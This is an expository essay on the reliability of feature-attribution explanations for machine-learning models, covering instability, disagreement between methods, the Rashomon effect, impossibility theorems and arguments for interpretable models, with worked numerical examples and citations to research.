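The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂) has a slope of 1 for x₁ and 10 · cos(1000x₂) for x₂. At x₂ = 0 the slope for x₂ is 10, so a gradient explanation ranks x₂ far above x₁. At x₂ = 0.0016 the slope for x₂ is close to zero and the ranking reverses, although the output has risen by only 0.01. Many neural networks consist of a huge number of nearly linear pieces, and the slopes can change just as abruptly where two pieces meet.

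In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and searched for alterations that changed the explanation as much as possible while the label stayed the same. They changed each pixel in small steps, by at most 8 brightness levels in total. In one example, the altered photograph of a truck kept its label, but the pixels rated most important were now in a cloud above the truck. The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb.

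Random changes also affected the explanations. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel at random by 8 levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. A viewer would notice less change than that figure suggests, because the importance maps kept largely the same shape and highlighted roughly the same region. The researchers had to search deliberately for changes that would move the whole region.

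Their experiments cover cases where somebody might tamper with an input to mislead a reader of the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a general measure of stability. For an input x with explanation scores E(x), they search nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A high value means that the scores change quickly around x. In tests of LIME, SHAP and five methods that use a network's internals, LIME and other methods that alter the input were generally less stable than gradient methods. In one test on photographs, a classifier labelled an image "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308 and a nearly identical image with probability 0.7307, but the gradient maps for the two images were very different.

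Some of the instability measured for LIME and SHAP may have been sampling noise. If two runs on the same input produce explanations that differ by 0.01, two runs on inputs 0.001 apart will give a ratio of explanation change to input change of about 10, even if the change in input has no effect on the explanation. An analyst using this ratio has to remove the randomness first to tell sampling noise from real sensitivity to the input.

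Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their results do not show that the methods are broken. A gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, both before and after the alteration. The explanation changes because the network's sensitivity has changed. In the sine wave example, 10 and 0 are both correct slopes for x₂.

Shapley values behave differently on the same model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how fast they can change as the input changes. Suppose that moving the input by a distance D changes the output by at most L × D. Then v(S), the output with only some features present, also changes by at most L × D if the method fills in missing features from a fixed baseline or from the marginal distribution. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change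 by at most 2L × D. In the example, L is about 10, so a step of 0.0016 can change an exact Shapley value by at most about 0.03. The actual change is 0.01, the same as the change in the output.

This gives a way to tell whether an unstable explanation reflects the model. If marginal SHAP scores jump by more than the limit between two neighbouring inputs, the jump must come from sampling, not the model. Conditional Shapley values have a looser limit, because a small change in one feature can greatly change which values are likely for the others. The limit is loosest when some features are nearly determined by the rest.

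Some methods avoid instability by averaging. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 makes the slopes for x₂ average to almost exactly 0, so the explanation becomes 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ at every input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's scores can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the standard deviation therefore halves this limit. With enough noise, the scores would be nearly the same for every input and would no longer describe the particular case.

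Smoothing can also hide a real weakness. Suppose the model has 100 features like x₂, each adding 0.01 · sin(1000x). SmoothGrad gives all of them a score of about zero, but moving all 100 from 0 to 0.0016 together raises the output by 1, as much as increasing x₁ by a full unit. The plain gradient looks erratic, but it correctly shows that the model is sensitive to tiny coordinated changes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults should see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the model and what it represents needs the influences that hold across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

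### Different methods and different baselines

Methods can also disagree when the input is unchanged and there is no sampling noise. The earlier function f = min(x, 1), which levels off at 1, has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the distance from baseline to input, 2, by the average slope along that path. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the whole path is flat and the score is 0.

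| Method | Score for x |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from 1.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over baselines between 0 and 2 | 0.25 |

All of these scores are correct. The gradient shows that a slight change in x would not change the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 shows that the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, and with a baseline of 1.5 it shows that the output is the same as at x = 1.5. A reader who sees only "importance of x: 0" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

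Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. That rules out 1.5 here. However, a feature that already equals its baseline value gets no credit, so with a black image as the baseline, black pixels always score zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its fur.

Baselines with the same output can also give different explanations. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the output is zero at the baselines (0, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 0). The baseline (0, 0) gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature along the straight path to the input and so determines the output. The baseline (0, 3) also gives all the credit to x₁, because only x₁ changes. The baseline (1, 0) gives it all to x₂, the only feature that changes.

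Shapley values give yet another result. With a baseline of (0, 0), whichever feature is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients uses the same baseline and its scores also add up to 1, but it credits the feature that limits the output along the path, while Shapley values treat both features as equally necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

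Averaging over many baselines avoids relying on one arbitrary point. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines this version formally and shows that it keeps several properties of the original. Someone must still choose the baselines, however, and that choice affects the score. For min(x, 1), the average score is 0.25 if the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and 0.5 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

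Mathematical conditions do not settle the choice of baseline either. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of conditions that each identify it uniquely within a class of methods. These conditions determine the formula, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

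### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The data scientists were mostly concerned about differences in which features ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

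The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. They used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features describing criminal defendants
- German Credit, with twenty features describing loan applicants
- AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles
- ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs

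They ran the sampling methods until adding samples hardly changed the scores, and on COMPAS they calculated the Shapley values exactly. Most of the disagreement they found must therefore come from the methods themselves.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news text. When Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

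The results for photographs depended on the size of the features. Rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, had a correlation of 0.90, while rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. A small shift in an importance map can reorder thousands of pixels even if the map still highlights the same object, so the pixel figure probably overstates how different the two maps would look to a person.

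In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

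Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. If a model relies on race, an analyst who expects it to rely on prior offences may reject the explanation that reveals the problem. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The group is small, but its answers are consistent with the lack of any accepted rule for choosing between explanations.

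### Why the methods give different answers

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement. They showed that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model to the complex one near the input, as LIME does. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches slopes, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients scales the input down towards a baseline of zero and matches slopes along the way. The gradient multiplied by the input is the limit of this method as the range of scaling shrinks to zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and match outputs, with occlusion removing one feature at a time. Some popular methods, including DeepLIFT, do not fit this scheme.

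This accounts for the two pairs that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data, as a linear model shows. Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂, and the output to be explained is at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients, 3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, with zero as the baseline, return each coefficient times the feature's value, 3 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. The methods disagree even though the model is simple and its formula is known, because x₁ has more effect per unit and x₂ contributes more to this output.

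Han and colleagues proved that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model can be accurate everywhere. Let d be the largest error of the best linear approximation to the model over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one set of nearby inputs, its largest error on some other set is at least d. The best explanation therefore depends on which changes to the input matter.

In one experiment, researchers compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For each method, they altered the features it ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as a better result. When they set the features to zero, the methods that scale inputs or switch features off did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Methods did better when the test changed features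 in a similar way to the methods themselves, which is one reason why measures of faithfulness can disagree.

Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model exactly when the model is linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. This rule suits a user who wants the model's coefficients, but a loan applicant who asks how much her debt contributed to her score, compared with having no debt, wants the coefficient multiplied by the amount of her debt.

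Their objection to on-off methods for continuous features is stronger. For f = sin(πx) at x = 1, switching the feature off moves x to 0, and the output is zero at both points. The feature therefore scores zero, even though the output falls steeply just above x = 1 and peaks at x = 0.5, which the method never tests.

### Does agreement show that an explanation is right?

Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they make the same kind of comparison. LIME and Kernel SHAP can agree because both run the model on the same unrealistic mixtures of features. Two methods can also agree when neither measures what the user wants to know. For the function min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient and integrated gradients with a baseline of 1.5 both give 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output by 1.

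Agreement between methods is more informative when they change the input in different ways. If the slope of the model's output at the input matches the average slope along the path to a distant baseline, the output may well change at a similar rate along the whole path. The slope could also vary along the path and have the same average by coincidence.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what the user already knew about the model, and concludes that common local explanations are not informative without assumptions about how simple or stable the model is. Suppose a user learns that the output at x = 2 is 1 and the slope is 0. Both facts fit min(x, 1), a model that always returns 1, and a model that drops to 0 at x = 2.1. Another method that correctly reports the same slope would not distinguish between these models. But if the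 user also knows that the slope changes by at most 0.1 per unit of x, the output must stay within 0.05 of 1 for every x between 1 and 3.

Another response is to train a model so that explanations of it agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between the scores from plain gradients and integrated gradients. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. Networks trained for more agreement lost some accuracy but remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets tested.

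The networks also became more nearly linear, but this does not fully explain the gain in agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear with an ordinary penalty on large parameters, and their explanations agreed hardly any better. This is because the gradient and integrated gradients can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear formula such as 3x₁ + x₂. To make the rankings match across many inputs, training might have to give a few features much larger coefficients than the rest. That would make the model easier to explain by changing which features it relies on.

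Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. On electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five features in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. This is good evidence that the explanations still distinguish useless features from useful ones, but it does not test whether they rank the useful ones correctly. The researchers also say that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable. The agreement concerns the newly trained model, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to learn which of two conflicting explanations was right about the model that rejected her.

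## If several models predict equally well, whose explanation counts?

Several models can often predict the same data about equally well while relying on different features. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. In his example, an analyst has 30 candidate features and wants the best regression equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 such equations, and many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations of this kind, and only one feature appears in more than one of them.

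A small change in the data or the training can lead to a different model. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on a problem with three features, with new random starting parameters each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

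### The range of importance across good models

Fisher and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. They choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set then contains every model in the class that satisfies

expected error of f ≤ expected error of the reference model + ε

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest permutation importance that a feature has across this set.

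Correlation can make the range very wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ from the earlier examples have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 2. The best model predicts x₁ + x₂ and has a squared error of 2. A model that ignores x₂ can predict 2x₁. This adds the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 0.2, so the error rises by only 10%.

| Model | Squared error | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
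|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2x₂ | 2.2 | 1 | 4.5 |

Among models within 10% of the best, the importance of x₁ ranges from 1, which means no reliance, to about 4.5. Fisher and colleagues also define a version of this measure that uses conditional permutation, which reduces the upper value to 1.35.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret, so they studied models that predict the score, using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Across the good models, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56, while shuffling age, prior offences and the type of charge multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. So race and sex probably matter less to the score than the other features, although the two ranges overlap slightly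 once they include sampling error. The conclusion also depends on at least one good model in the class relying on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without the formula.

Finding the extremes is a separate problem for each class of models. Fisher and colleagues solved it for linear and kernel models but not for neural networks. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists later methods that compute or approximate the whole Rashomon set for decision trees, risk scores and some other types of model.

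The best model's importance ranking can be unusual among models that predict nearly as well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones), was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on the "bank" dataset. Using the 100 best trees instead of one raised τ for "bank" to 0.64.

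### Why no ranking suits every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the higher score.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that training might produce.
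- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

The proof starts with two good models, one that scores income above debt and one that scores debt above income. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. Whichever order it uses, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that scores the features the other way.

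The argument assumes that two such models exist. Symmetry guarantees this when two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs in any good model that scores them unequally produces a new model with the same expected error but with the two scores exchanged. Conditional Shapley values don't avoid the problem, because the swap exchanges them too.

Correlated features must also be about equally important to swap importance ranks often between models. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted tree models on measurements of breast tumours. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks 48% of the time, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance did so only 2% of the time. It is unclear how large the difference in importance must be to prevent frequent swaps. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the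 two features' true effects, the features swapped ranks 48% of the time in one of their simulations and never in another.

Noise in the explanation method cannot account for most of this instability. When the researchers trained 20 neural networks on the tumour data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had unstable rankings. When they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background data, only 47 pairs were unstable.

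In one example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times. The model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, and SHAP ranks income first in about half of the runs and the ratio first in the others. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so an applicant might read "insufficient income" or "excessive debt-to-income ratio" depending on the random seed.

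The figure of one half is hypothetical. When Caraker and colleagues simulated credit data in which the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped only 8% of the time. In real data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs they found was unstable. But in another simulation, which split income into five correlated sources such as salary and bonus, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants had a top reason that depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

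### How lopsided can one model's scores be?

A boosted model adds up many small decision trees and trains each new tree on the errors that the earlier ones left. If the first tree splits on x₁, it can use up most of the information that x₁ shares with x₂. Caraker and colleagues assume that it uses up all of it. What x₂ can still contribute is then the part that x₁ does not predict, which has variance 1 − r², where r is the correlation. They also assume that later trees choose the two features in the proportion 1 to 1 − r², and that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. This gives

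score of x₁ ÷ score of x₂ = 1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.9 the ratio is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3, even if the two features are equally useful.

Real boosted models were much less lopsided at high correlations. The researchers counted splits in models trained on simulated data:

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
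| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

For the deeper trees, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, so the formula doesn't account for whatever causes most of the imbalance. The gap at depth 1 arises partly because a single split captures only part of a feature's information. Scores are also only loosely related to splits. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and their impossibility theorem does not depend on it.

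### How common are unstable rankings?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. For each dataset, they trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds, using 80% of the rows and 80% of the features for each tree. They then compared the average size of the SHAP values for every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models (three or more) ranked the two features differently from the majority.

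By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. A dataset with many features can have thousands of pairs, and a single unstable pair makes the whole dataset count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much. The survey did not measure how often the most important feature changed, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% figure that way.

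The researchers call 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is close to 10%. But chance can also inflate the count, since a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had ten such pairs that varied independently, it would count as unstable more than half the time.

### Averaging and reporting ties

Since the three properties conflict, one option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues retrain the model many times, average each feature's SHAP score across the retrained models, and report a tie when they cannot tell which of two features ranks higher. The deployed model does not change. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of swapped ranks from 18.7% to 3.7%.

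Averages are almost never equal, so the analyst needs a rule for when to treat two scores as tied. The paper divides the average difference between the scores by its standard error and treats the pair as unstable if the result is below 1.96. Ranking a close pair reliably may require many models. For the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the order flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. It never flipped with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was probably just one set of that size to average. Their formula gives an estimate of about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

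Reporting features as tied omits how a particular model ranks them. Their average importance across models may not describe any model either. If half of the retrained models predict 2x₁ and the other half predict 2x₂, the average importance is about 2.7 for each feature, although no model uses both.

Breiman suggested averaging the models' predictions instead of choosing one model. He cited a study of toxic chemicals that combined many logistic regressions, each limited to four features. The combination was more accurate and more stable than a single four-feature model. But it replaces the original model with a larger one that is harder to interpret.

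### One deployed model, or the data?

Someone who wants to learn about the data can reasonably require stable explanations. If equally good models rank income and debt differently, the data are not enough to show which matters more, and it is better to report a tie.

A rejected applicant usually wants to know why the lender's model rejected her. Only one model made that decision, so the explanation of that model may be the right one even if the explanation would differ for a retrained model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, so their claim that an audit for hidden discrimination can be a coin flip applies to conclusions meant to hold after retraining. An auditor who has the deployed model can find out what that model relies on.

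If some of the other good models would have approved the applicant's loan, the lender's choice of model affected the outcome. A faithful explanation of the chosen model will not reveal this.

Differences between explanations may also exaggerate how much the models differ. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best. When SHAP gave two models different top features, they shifted each of those features by a fixed amount. They expected each model to react more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. This did not happen in 76% of such cases for house prices and 66% for wine quality, which was close to the results for random scores.

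Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method. But shifting a feature measures the model's sensitivity to it, while SHAP measures the feature's contribution relative to background data. Some of the failures may therefore come from comparing different quantities. The models' top features differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. LIME gave all 27 good wine models the same top feature, either because that feature dominates or because LIME hides differences between the models.

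In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) proposes reporting a set of explanations rather than one. Li trained five accurate models on simulated credit scores, generated by a linear formula with four independent features. SHAP ranked the two strongest features correctly for all five models. For two models, it swapped the two weakest features because their true scores, 25 and 24, were so close. Rankings can therefore vary between accurate models even when the features are uncorrelated.

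In Li's method, one language model agent writes explanations in plain language, another makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions. The combined explanations made predictions more accurate in tests on customer churn, patient survival and clicks on live streams. Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data. Such explanations may help a company understand its customers, but a rejected loan applicant cannot learn from them what the lender's model computed.

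### Choosing a model that people can read

If many models predict about equally well, one of them may be simple enough to need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a large set of good models often contains one this simple, and that people should use it for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can be based on the wrong features even when it imitates the model well. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as a feature, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could have used race to imitate scores that COMPAS had calculated from other features.

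An algorithm can search for a readable model by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The search can be very slow, but an algorithm called CORELS found the best list of rules for the Broward County data in under a minute. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
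- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which readable and complex machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

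Her other evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team could read the models, which helped them correct the data and discover false assumptions, and this improved the predictions significantly.

Breiman disagreed, writing that simple models are generally not the most accurate. He compared random forests, which combine many decision trees, with single trees. On a diabetes dataset the error rates were close, at 24.2% for the forest and 25.3% for the single tree. In letter recognition, the forest had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for the single tree.

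Those single trees were not the best possible, because the algorithm chose one split at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. A better search would probably not close the gap on letters, though, since a tree needs at least 26 endpoints to have one for each letter.

The house price data used by Spieker and colleagues are a harder case for Rudin, because they are tabular and have only eight features. All 16 models within 15% of the lowest error were boosted trees, and none of the linear models qualified. But the 85 candidates did not include small trees chosen by an exhaustive search, or additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. The test therefore does not show whether a readable model could have qualified.

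Rudin limits her main claim to structured data with meaningful features, where she says readable models and black boxes often do not differ significantly in accuracy. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but that is one researcher's experience rather than a survey. She also concedes that readable models can take more computing time and expertise, and that companies may earn less from a formula anyone can copy. The choice of model also depends on how much accuracy people will give up. A model whose error is 10% higher may be acceptable for setting a price but not for detecting cancer.

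### What readable models leave unsolved

Breiman's three equations are all short enough to read, but they differ on which features matter. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) notes that the Rashomon effect prevents people who model how data arise from determining which model generated the data. With a readable model, people can see what it computes, but not whether its features are the ones that matter in the world.

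Correlated features make even a simple formula easy to misread. Someone who sees the model 2x₁ might conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, although 2x₂ predicts equally well and x₁ + x₂ predicts better. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found a similar substitution in simulated data with a correlation of 0.9. Among 1,000 good models limited to ten features each, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 and had a similar importance score. Someone who saw only one of these models would not know that one of its features could be swapped for another.

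Some neural networks are designed to be readable by first scoring concepts that people understand and then predicting from those scores. A bird classifier, for example, might score "red wings" and "long beak" before naming the species. But the scores can carry hidden information. If two species both have red wings and the network scores one 0.91 and the other 0.90, the final step can use the difference to tell them apart, while a reader sees only that both have red wings. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this hidden signal, and any fall in accuracy would show how much the model had depended on it.

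For many tasks, nobody knows of a readable model that performs well. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. One partial solution is a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. A person can look at the matching examples, but the network's calculation of similarity may be as hard to follow as any other. No known set of rules short enough to read could replace a large language model for open-ended work such as translating a novel or writing software.

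Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Such a ban would have little effect where nobody has looked for a readable model. Her weaker proposal is to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would force them to try such methods, though an organisation that wanted to keep its black box might put little effort into them.

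## What has been proved about the limits of feature attribution?

When no interpretable model performs well enough, people have to rely on post hoc attribution scores, and several theorems limit what they can learn from them. The collinearity theorem concerned rankings that should hold across retrained models. The theorems below apply to a single fixed model, even when its scores have no sampling error.

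### Same score, opposite behaviour

Consider two models with one feature:

f = x

g = 3x − 2x²

Suppose models f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients give x a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −1. Someone at x = 1 who wants a slightly higher output should raise x in f and lower it in g, but she cannot tell from the score which model she has.

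The cause is completeness, which means that the scores sum to the model's output for the input being explained minus its average output over the baseline data. With only one feature, its score must equal that difference, so every complete method gives 1 here. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result for methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, such as x₁² + 3x₂, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

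Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. The user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with x" and "the output falls with x". She sees only the scores and may apply any rule to them, including a random one. Specificity is her lowest chance of a correct answer across all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is her lowest chance across all models that fit the second. If she ignores the scores and flips a coin, both are 0.5. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

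specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as described near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition, because many of them consist of linear pieces.

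The proof changes the model only outside the range the user asks about. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 0.8 and 1.2. Two models both output 1 at x = 1, but one has a slope of 1 over that range and the other has a slope of −1. If each model continues below 0.8 as a straight line that reaches 0 at x = 0, both get a score of 1. If the lines reach −4 instead, both get a score of 5. Any score is therefore compatible with either behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

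### Can fail, or always fails?

The theorem shows that attributions can fail, but not that they always do. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so one pair of models is enough to prove the bound. The proof does not show how often trained models resemble such a pair. The score of 1 is also correct as the difference from the baseline for both f and g. Knowing more about the model can help too. A user who knows that it is linear, for example, can divide the score by the distance from the baseline to get the exact slope. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

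They also studied how often the sign of a score is wrong across a simple family of models. For the model ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline data with an average of 0 and an average square of 0.5, the score at x = 1 is 0.5a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens in 29% of draws. The published proposition gives an error rate of at least 25% for a wider range of baselines, but its proof assumes, without stating it, that the baseline average is zero. With a single baseline of 0.8, which the proposition also allows, the signs differ in only 2% of draws, because a complete score behaves more like the slope as the baseline gets closer to the input.

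Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They took 20 test cases per dataset, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the change and whether they identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

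Part of this result comes from how the researchers read the scores. In the direction test, they took a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. But for the linear model 2x, with data that average 0, the SHAP score at x = −1 is −2, even though raising x raises the output. The researchers had centred every tabular feature on its average, so this rule would give the wrong direction for roughly half of all values even in a linear model. Integrated gradients avoids the problem if the baseline is each feature's minimum, because no value lies below it, and that baseline generally worked better than zero. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about trained networks.

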